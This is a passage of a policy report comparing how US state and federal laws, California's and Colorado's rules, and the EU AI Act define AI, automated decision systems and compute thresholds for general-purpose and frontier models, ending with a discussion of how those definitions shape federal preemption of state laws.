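Which software the definition covers depends on whether this second sentence sets conditions or only describes typical systems. If it sets conditions, a system must do all three things, because the word "and" joins them. Software that runs on hand-written rules would then fail the second condition, since no automated analysis produced its rules. If the sentence is only a description, the first sentence alone defines AI. It would cover a program that approves or refuses claims under rules chosen by officials, because that program makes decisions for human-defined objectives. The wording permits either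 reading, though a court would probably hesitate to treat three specific functions as having no legal effect.

The wording also predates ChatGPT and doesn't mention generated content. Adams and colleagues think it covers generative AI anyway, because these models work by prediction, but they recommend that Congress adopt the OECD's later text to remove the doubt. Six executive orders issued between 2023 and 2025, under Presidents Biden and Trump, use the 2020 definition unchanged.

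### The OECD wording in state laws

Most state bills also use the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word, according to *AI Policy Defined* (2025), an article from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Exceptions include a Georgia bill that defined AI by its ability to "emulate a human cognitive process", which again compares AI with people.

MultiState says Colorado's 2024 AI law follows the 2019 text, but the law's operative phrases, "any explicit or implicit objective" and "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", come from the 2023 revision.

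Colorado copied the OECD's definition but added nothing like the EU's recital 12, which excludes systems based purely on hand-written rules. Adams and colleagues read the Colorado definition as covering rule-based and statistical systems as well as machine learning, so the same verb may cover more systems in Colorado than in the EU. They also observe that the OECD wording covers a traditional weather forecast calculated from physics equations. This would have done little harm in Colorado, because the law's main duties applied only to systems that made decisions about consumers, which a weather forecast does not do.

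### The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the decision trigger

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 defined an "automated decision system" as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers", according to the text reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*. The definition mentions machine learning, statistics and AI only as examples of where the process might come from, so it does not depend on what counts as intelligent.

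This wording covers simple software that does serious harm. *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2024) argues that existing government definitions describe these systems so poorly that many escape scrutiny. Its examples include software that determines who loses food subsidies and how much health care a person can receive.

The drawback is that nearly all business software "facilitates" some decision that affects consumers. Under this definition, a shop manager who checks last month's sales on a spreadsheet before changing the opening hours is using an automated decision system. Later versions of the bill address this with a second term. The U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) defines an "augmented critical decision process" as one that uses an automated decision system to make a "critical decision". Senators kept that structure in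 the U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), so the definition of an automated decision system remains wide and the list of critical decisions limits what the bill covers.

A single document can use both approaches. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, took its definition of AI from the 2020 act. But its definition of "crime forecasting" included forecasts "generated without machines" from historical crime statistics, so that term applied whether or not a computer was involved.

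### How copying spreads a definition

Copying a definition from an existing law saves work and makes laws easier to compare, but it also brings in that law's assumptions. In interviews with legislative staff, Aspen Digital found the same wording in laws with very different goals, often without the companion terms that had once limited it.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and Brown University have tried to measure copying between bills. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 in Congress and 1,564 in the states and Washington, D.C. They then searched these for text from three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from Workday, which sells human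 resources software. The other two came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model laws for state legislators.

A program splits each bill into sentences, drops those shorter than ten words, and compares the model bill's sentences with the real bill's. The fewer insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into the other, the higher the score. A real bill counts as "highly similar" if at least ten sentences from the model bill score 80 per cent or more.

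| Model bill | Similar bills in 2023 | In 2024 | In early 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Some of the copying was extensive. The AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in Congress in 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence for sentence but leaves out the part on data security. Matches with Workday's bill fell after journalists reported on it in 2024, and Pham and colleagues suggest the publicity may have contributed.

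At most 25 of the 1,804 bills were matches, but this doesn't show that copied definitions are rare, because the test would miss most of them. Its threshold is ten sentences, and a definition of AI is usually one or two sentences long. A bill that adopts a definition by citing "15 U.S.C. 9401(3)" copies no sentences at all. The study is good evidence that a few organisations' templates reached several legislatures, but the evidence for the spread of the definitions themselves comes from the less systematic reading by Aspen Digital and MultiState.

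About 30 per cent of the bills in the sample mainly set up task forces. A broad definition in such a bill only gives the task force more to discuss. If a legislator later copies that definition into a bill with penalties, it determines who can be penalized.

Pham and colleagues also mapped how the defined terms within a bill depend on each other, and found that some definitions are circular. The older Fair Credit Reporting Act has the same problem. It defines a "consumer report" as a communication from a "consumer reporting agency", and a consumer reporting agency as a business that assembles information to supply consumer reports. Data brokers, which buy and sell personal information, have used this circularity to argue that they are not agencies because they don't sell reports. A drafter who copies one term from such a pair without checking the other could allow companies to make the same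 argument under a new law.

The number of "AI bills" also depends on the definition used. MultiState counted 1,136 for the 2025 sessions, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted 210 because it includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, then rewrote it to replace a definition based on what a system can do with one based on its use in decisions. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of that change.

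Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated any "high-risk artificial intelligence system". A system was high-risk if it met the OECD-style definition of AI and either made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions concerned education, employment, lending and other financial services, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. According to MultiState, a "substantial factor" is generated by an AI system, assists in making the decision, and can alter the outcome.

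The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from using an AI system. Businesses that used the systems had to manage risks and assess likely effects in advance. A lighter duty, to tell consumers they were dealing with an AI system, applied even if the system was not high-risk.

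Industry groups and free-market advocates opposed laws of this type, warning that they would hold back innovation. Gluck and colleagues found that only five bills on high-risk AI or automated decisions got beyond one legislative chamber in 2025, and that no state enacted a new free-standing law of this kind. Colorado postponed the start of its own law from February to June 2026.

### Colorado's 2026 law

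In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law's scope now depends on the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead of "artificial intelligence system". ADMT is any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output for making, guiding or assisting a decision about an individual. The output can be a score, a ranking, a prediction or just "other information". When a business uses ADMT to "materially influence" a consequential decision, the technology becomes "covered ADMT" and legal duties apply.

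| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI that infers how to generate outputs | Any computation on personal data that helps to decide about an individual |
| Link to the decision | Output assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Output is more than a minimal factor and does affect the outcome |
| Areas | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| People protected | Colorado residents | Also outsiders whom a business assesses for an opportunity in Colorado |
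| Calculators and databases | Excluded, unless they play a substantial part in a consequential decision | Excluded |
| Spreadsheets | The same | Excluded if a human must analyse them and they use no machine learning |

The change in the technology covered widens Colorado's law. Nobody has to establish whether software infers, so Colorado has no equivalent of European insurers' dispute over logistic regression. The personal data requirement excludes little, because decisions about individuals normally use facts about them.

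The change in how an output must be linked to the decision is harder to judge. Under the 2024 act, the output only had to be capable of altering the outcome, whereas under the 2026 act it must have affected the outcome. A rejected tenant may struggle to prove that a score made the difference. But the new text lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways of affecting an outcome. MultiState described "materially influence" as a lower bar than "substantial factor" when it appeared in a Massachusetts bill. In Colorado's version, much will depend on the attorney general, who may issue rules that presume influence in certain cases.

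The exclusions reverse some of this expansion in coverage. Under Colorado's 2024 law, a listed tool such as a calculator lost its exemption if it played a substantial part in a consequential decision. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly removed that condition and left "calculators" undefined. It also excluded tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. Suppose a recruiter uses a chatbot to condense each of 400 applications into a paragraph, and it omits one candidate's most relevant job. The candidate may lose the interview, but the tool may not count as ADMT because it produced a summary rather than a score. Another clause, on what counts as a consequential decision, exempts summaries only if the system produces no inference that materially influences the outcome. The two clauses overlap, so this stricter test will have little effect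 if the first clause already excludes the tool.

The act exempts a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its content in such decisions. An employer who ranks applicants with an ordinary chatbot, in violation of that policy, plainly intends such a use. The exemption should not apply to that employer, though the drafters could have made this clearer.

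Other people gain or lose coverage through the companion terms:

- People whose cases go through hand-written software gain protection, as do non-residents applying for jobs in Colorado.
- Customers of small firms gain too. The 2024 act had lighter duties for many businesses with fewer than 50 employees, and the 2026 act has no such concession.
- Clients of legal services lose protection. So, it seems, do freelancers, because the employment category now requires a possible employer-employee relationship.
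- People whom facial recognition misidentifies during a fraud check may also lose it. In 2024 the exemption for anti-fraud technology did not extend to facial recognition. The new exemption for fraud prevention includes identity verification and has no such limit.

The 2026 act largely exempts hospitals and other bodies covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. It treats insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms.

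The duties changed in the opposite direction from the definition. The general duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination is gone, along with the advance assessments. The remaining duties mostly concern information. A developer must document a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. A business must give notice that it uses covered ADMT and keep records for three years. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

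Ordinary discrimination law still applies to all of these decisions, and the 2026 act states that both developers and users of the technology can be liable under that law. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a business will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. In its budget for the first year, the legislature assumes less than half of one extra post, at $46,190.

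Colorado's law now covers more kinds of software but requires much less of the businesses that use it, so comparing only the definitions would wrongly suggest that the law had been strengthened. A rejected applicant is more likely to find out that software was involved, but the company is less likely to have checked it for bias beforehand. The lighter duties may also explain why the broader definition was acceptable, since sending a notice about a simple formula costs far less than auditing it.

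### California's privacy rules

California also uses the term ADMT, but treats human involvement differently. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote its rules under the state's existing privacy law, and Adams and colleagues trace the rules' approach to the Algorithmic Accountability Act. An early draft covered technology that replaced a human decision-maker or substantially helped one decide. The rules the agency adopted in 2025 cover only technology that completely or substantially replaces human decision-making.

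"Substantially" means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so a signature alone isn't enough.

The early draft covered an employer whose recruiter treats a software score as the main factor but also reads each application. The final rules do not cover the same employer, even though the software, the applicants and the score are unchanged.

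Colorado sets a similar standard for "meaningful human review", under which the reviewer must have training, look at the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. People in Colorado can request such a review after an unfavourable decision, whereas in California it takes the system outside the rules altogether. California's approach gives businesses a reason to employ competent reviewers, but it also makes the law's scope depend on how carefully those reviewers read, which a regulator can't discover by inspecting the software.

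### Three test systems under both approaches

It is unclear whether **the benefits calculator** counts as AI under the capability definitions. It might meet the fourth part of section 238(g), since it does work that a caseworker would otherwise do by thinking. It falls outside the 2020 federal definition if that definition's sentence about models sets conditions that a system must meet. It is much easier to classify under a decision definition, because it computes an outcome for a named household. It is an automated decision system under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and it fits Colorado's description of ADMT.

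Colorado's act might still not apply to the welfare office, for two reasons. The office could argue that its program is one of the excluded "calculators", but a court should reject this, because the act expressly covers decisions on eligibility for public benefits and the word appears in a list of everyday tools such as spell-checkers. The more serious problem is that the duties fall on persons "doing business in Colorado", and the act doesn't make clear whether that includes a public office. A private company that sold the program to the office would have duties as a developer, but the office might have none.

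The credit score from logistic regression is AI under the capability definitions, most clearly under section 238(g), which names machine learning and has no exception for simple or familiar methods. It also meets both decision definitions, regardless of the statistical method used. In Colorado, it is covered ADMT if the bank gives it any real weight. The effect on lenders is modest because a notice that a bank already sends under federal credit law can satisfy the state's notice duties if it contains the same information.

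The job-applicant ranking tool learned from data, so it is AI under every capability definition considered here. But an employer's main duties under Colorado's 2024 act also depended on the "substantial factor" test. Under the 2026 act, the tool is covered if its ranking affects who gets the job, whether or not a person signs off on the decision. In California, coverage may depend on how the manager reviews the ranking. The tool is ADMT if the manager approves the top five names without opening the applications, but not if the manager reads the applications, weighs them against the ranking and is free to choose someone else.

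## Which models does a training-compute threshold cover?

A training-compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), regardless of how it is later used. Lawmakers use these thresholds to regulate large general-purpose models, which decision-based laws like Colorado's don't cover until someone uses one to choose tenants or rank job applicants. The EU treats models above about 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose and adds heavier duties above 10^25. US legislators have settled on 10^26.

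### Why lawmakers chose a number

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A company can't easily check its product against this definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a list of required capabilities as unworkable. They use training compute instead because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate.

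Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because they have to reserve chips and money in advance. By contrast, nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the notice may be due well before training ends.

Computation is expensive, so a high threshold also spares small developers. Congressman Scott Franklin, a sponsor of a federal bill with a 10^26 threshold, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

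Renting enough chips to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $11 million, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would cost roughly $110 million. These estimates assume a rent of $2 per chip-hour and a chip from the Commission's examples that can perform 989 trillion operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach the two thresholds in about 23 and 234 days. A well-funded start-up could afford $11 million, so the EU's threshold protects small companies less than the American one does.

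Training compute is only indirect evidence of danger. It suggests how capable a model is, but two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of very different quality because their data and methods differ. How dangerous a capable model is also depends on who can use it and what safeguards it has. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and doesn't present it as a measure of harm.

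The Commission also does not consider safeguards when it classifies a model. A provider cannot leave the "systemic risk" category by showing that its safeguards work, though it can count them towards its duties. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny of its safeguards by asserting that they were good.

### The EU's thresholds

The figure of 10^23 comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the AI Act. Under a recital in the Act, models with at least a billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights) that are trained on a large amount of data should count as general-purpose. To turn this into a compute figure, the Commission looked at eight models of about that size, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its earlier draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law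 firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

A model with more parameters does not always take more compute to train. Of the eight models, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23 floating-point operations, while one with only 600 million exceeds that level because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

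To meet the Commission's criterion, a model must also be able to generate language, or to make images or video from text. Meeting the criterion is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. For example, the Commission says that a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Neither is a weather model trained with the same amount of compute. But a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

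Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model free of charge under a genuinely open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a provider has a reasonable argument for exemption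 if its model passes the threshold but is far less capable than those models.

The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, as its *General FAQ* explains. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to the Commission's answers on AI agents, a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive. This power makes the EU's threshold less rigid, but the Commission cannot designate a narrow model, however dangerous it is.

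### The one-third rule

Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator it uses is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

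For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, one third of the original compute. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported during the consultation that the EU's AI Office assumed no existing modification of a systemic-risk model was that large. The Commission says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, its limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Oddly, a company that knows a very large model took 10^26 FLOP to train can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, ten times as much as a company that doesn't know.

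A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it must document only its own changes. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version and must notify the Commission. The rule on modifications doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

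The rule makes sense for documentation, since a small modification usually needs little explanation. It works less well for safety, because a company could use a tiny fraction of the original compute to fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. That change would be significant but would fall well below the one-third figure.

### What changed in the EU in 2026

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives it as 10^25. We found no later amendment, and no revision of the 10^23 figure or the one-third rule.

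The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of Parliament. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

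The main change in 2026 was that the duties for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine anyone who breaks them (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The duties have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

### The American threshold and its revenue tests

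Three states have laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions and thresholds as close copies of those in California and New York. Illinois also requires an audit by an independent third party.

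All three laws define a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on each new one and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 315's $500 million threshold applies to the company's annual revenue, so a large company has the full duties for a frontier model even if that model has earned nothing. Capitol News Illinois incorrectly described the bill as covering models that themselves generate more than $500 million a year, which would exclude a new model until it had earned that much.

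In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. A laboratory funded entirely by investors could therefore have trained the world's most capable model without any duties under the draft's frontier rules.

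The sponsors removed that condition from the bill they introduced in July, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is now a frontier developer and has basic reporting duties. Two higher tiers depend on money over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit.
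- A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A government-licensed organisation must also assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, earns $100 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. It would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. The federal test is better because spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company can build. But if the same company had no revenue, it would have only the basic duties under both the Act and the state laws.

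The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and no later action is known. If the bill passed, a Commerce Department official could raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold.

### Working out the compute

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

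C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the weights to reduce its error.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares this model with two larger ones, assuming that all three generate text and can do a wide range of tasks.

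| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | EU rules | US frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | Frontier model in California, New York and Illinois, and under the FRONTIER Act if Congress passes it |

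In the EU, the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model must look for systemic risks and try to reduce them. None of the American frontier laws applies to the model, even if the provider also sells it in the US, because training it took little more than a third of the compute needed to reach their threshold.

The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P should be the number used per token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, its compute is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and slightly less than the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, so a model's advertised size can be a poor guide to its legal status.

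Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

### Which computation counts

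For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the computation that directly adjusts the model's weights, but for the 10^25 threshold, providers must add up nearly all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples made by a model) | Yes, including examples the developer throws away |
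| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research that only teaches the staff something | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's answers | No |

If a developer generates 100 private examples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Compute spent on a failed experiment in making such data does not count if the developer discards the results. The Commission doesn't discuss failed training runs separately, but by the same logic, an abandoned training run should not count. A run that crashes and restarts from its last saved weights should count in full, because the final model still builds on the earlier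 training.

The exclusion for larger models matters most in distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a bigger one. The small model can gain much of the bigger one's ability, but the compute used to train the bigger model doesn't count toward the small model's total. This gives developers one way to stay below a threshold. The compute used to generate the bigger model's answers still counts if those answers are private training data.

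The FRONTIER Act's counting rule is much shorter. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other substantial modification". The definition leaves unclear whether synthetic data or abandoned runs count. The bill also defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as adding a feature. Such a change may involve no training.

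The bill also has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its wording leaves unclear whether a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model has "trained" a frontier model and become a frontier developer itself. Read literally, the counting rule adds the compute from the original training run to the firm's own, so even a day of fine-tuning could be enough. But the sponsors' stated aim of covering a handful of companies suggests that the firm should not count as a frontier developer.

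### How many models exceed each threshold

Outsiders can only estimate how many models each threshold covers, because developers often don't publish their parameters, tokens or chip use.

A Commission spokesperson said companies should find it fairly easy to work out whether the 10^23 threshold covers their own models, according to The Stack, a technology news site. There is no known count of covered models across all developers.

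Available counts of models above the 10^25 threshold conflict. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* gave a count of 12 "notable" models, citing an April 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. A month later, Tech Jack Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* gave more than 30, also citing Epoch AI. Developers are unlikely to have released enough models in a month to explain the difference, so the two counts may have used different inclusion criteria. Both are secondhand and weak evidence, though Bertuzzi's report that tens of models were about to pass the threshold suggests a number in the dozens by now. The Commission should have a better figure, because providers have to notify it of models that meet the threshold.

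There is no known reliable count of models above 10^26, and no known count of the companies above each threshold. Franklin's "handful of companies" describes whom the sponsors meant to cover and is not a count.

### The two remaining test systems

Training-compute thresholds best fit large general-purpose models. The EU classifies such a model as general-purpose even before anyone has chosen a use for it, and presumes that it poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The American frontier laws cover a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and the developer's revenue then determines whether heavier duties apply. The developer of a model behind a popular chatbot could therefore have extensive safety duties in the EU and none under the American laws.

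**The small biological model** falls outside all of these rules. Training one with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of DNA data, for example, would take about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of the EU's lowest threshold and a tiny fraction of the American one. More computation wouldn't necessarily bring it in, because the Commission's criterion requires a model to generate language, images or video, and this one generates biological sequences. The American definition requires broad training data and a design intended for general use.

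Designing proteins, predicting mutations and reading genomes are probably too narrow a range of tasks to make the model general-purpose in the EU, given how the Commission treats weather models. The Commission can't designate it as a systemic risk without that status either. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, had a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

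## What happens when a definition decides which state laws are overridden?

When a law imposes duties on AI, a broader definition applies those duties to more systems. In a preemption clause, the part of a federal law that overrides state law, a broader definition removes more protections because it stops states from regulating more systems. Suppose a definition covers any statistical score used in a decision. A law that requires lenders to give notice would then protect a borrower whose credit score comes from a regression, but a preemption clause with the same definition could cancel the notice that the borrower's state already requires.

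### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in its budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. A Senate committee's version would instead have withheld federal broadband money from states that enforced such laws.

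*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) sets out two definitions. An AI system was "any data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that used AI "in whole or in part". On that wording, a word processor with one predictive-text feature is an AI system. An automated decision system was a computational process that was derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" and issued a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

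The second definition is about as broad as the one in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but the moratorium had no list of critical decisions to narrow it. The moratorium's main limits were exceptions for laws that helped companies adopt AI, generally applicable laws and, in the House version, criminal penalties.

Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, assessed 16 state laws already in force or enacted, and judged that six would probably have been overridden and another eight might have been. The eight included a Texas privacy law that lets people opt out of automated profiling, and laws in New York, Connecticut and Utah that restrict what social-media companies may show to children or do with their data. The definition arguably covers ranking posts for a feed, because that is a computational process that issues recommendations.

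Haykel concedes that Congress did not appear to be targeting privacy or social-media laws, and that a court might have let them stand for that reason. Texas would have had a good defence, since its law governs the handling of personal data in general. But a state could not have been sure of enforcing its law until it won that argument in court.

Only two of the 16 laws looked safe from being overridden, because both govern how state agencies use AI, which Haykel did not consider interstate commerce. A state's rules for hand-written software like the benefits calculator might also have survived, because such software isn't derived from data. For the same reason, the affected households lose protection under the EU's AI Act.

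Senators shortened the moratorium to five years and then voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The June 2026 discussion draft had a narrower clause. For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Three definitions determine what that means:

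- **Model:** in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), "the set of parameter values or weights" that defines a mathematical function, calculated from training data by machine learning.
- **Development:** what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment". This includes setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe or capable enough to release.
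- **Deploy:** to make a model available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

The clause exempted generally applicable laws and laws on the use or deployment of AI. It also exempted common-law remedies, such as suing a company for negligence, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

### Bullock's argument and the missing word

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, praised the draft's safety rules but called its preemption "sweeping". Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues in five steps:

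1. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles what it means.
2. The phrase is narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates". Under the latter, which comes from the federal law on junk e-mail, a court looks only at what a state law says on its face.
3. Courts have interpreted comparable phrases by asking what a state law does. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain meat because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", whose operations federal law reserved to itself.
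4. The draft defines development broadly.
5. The clause would therefore probably override any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop AI, even if the law is written as a rule on deployment.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock in the newsletter Out of Control, agrees that courts would stop states from evading preemption through clever drafting, but objects that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". Far more people and companies build AI systems than train models. State laws usually call anyone who builds an AI product a "developer", but under the draft much of that work takes place after a model's deployment, so states could still regulate it.

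Texas, for example, forbids developing an AI system with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock counts this as a law on development. According to the newsletter, however, the law concerns systems, and Texas cannot seek civil penalties over a system until someone has deployed it.

The missing word weakens Bullock's fifth step. The third step is also less secure than it looks, because the purpose stated in the draft's findings is to preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. A law can affect model development without targeting it, so a court could rely on the findings to leave in place laws with only an indirect effect.

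But the reply makes model development sound rarer than it is under the draft. To show how few companies do it, the newsletter's author cites frontier models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the draft's definition of a model has no minimum size or cost. If regression counts as machine learning, the fitted weights in the postcard credit formula would meet that definition, and a bank that fits its own credit score would be developing an AI model. So would a vendor that trains its own tool for ranking job applicants. If a state required that vendor to test the model for racial bias before selling it, the clause would probably override the requirement, even under the newsletter's reading.

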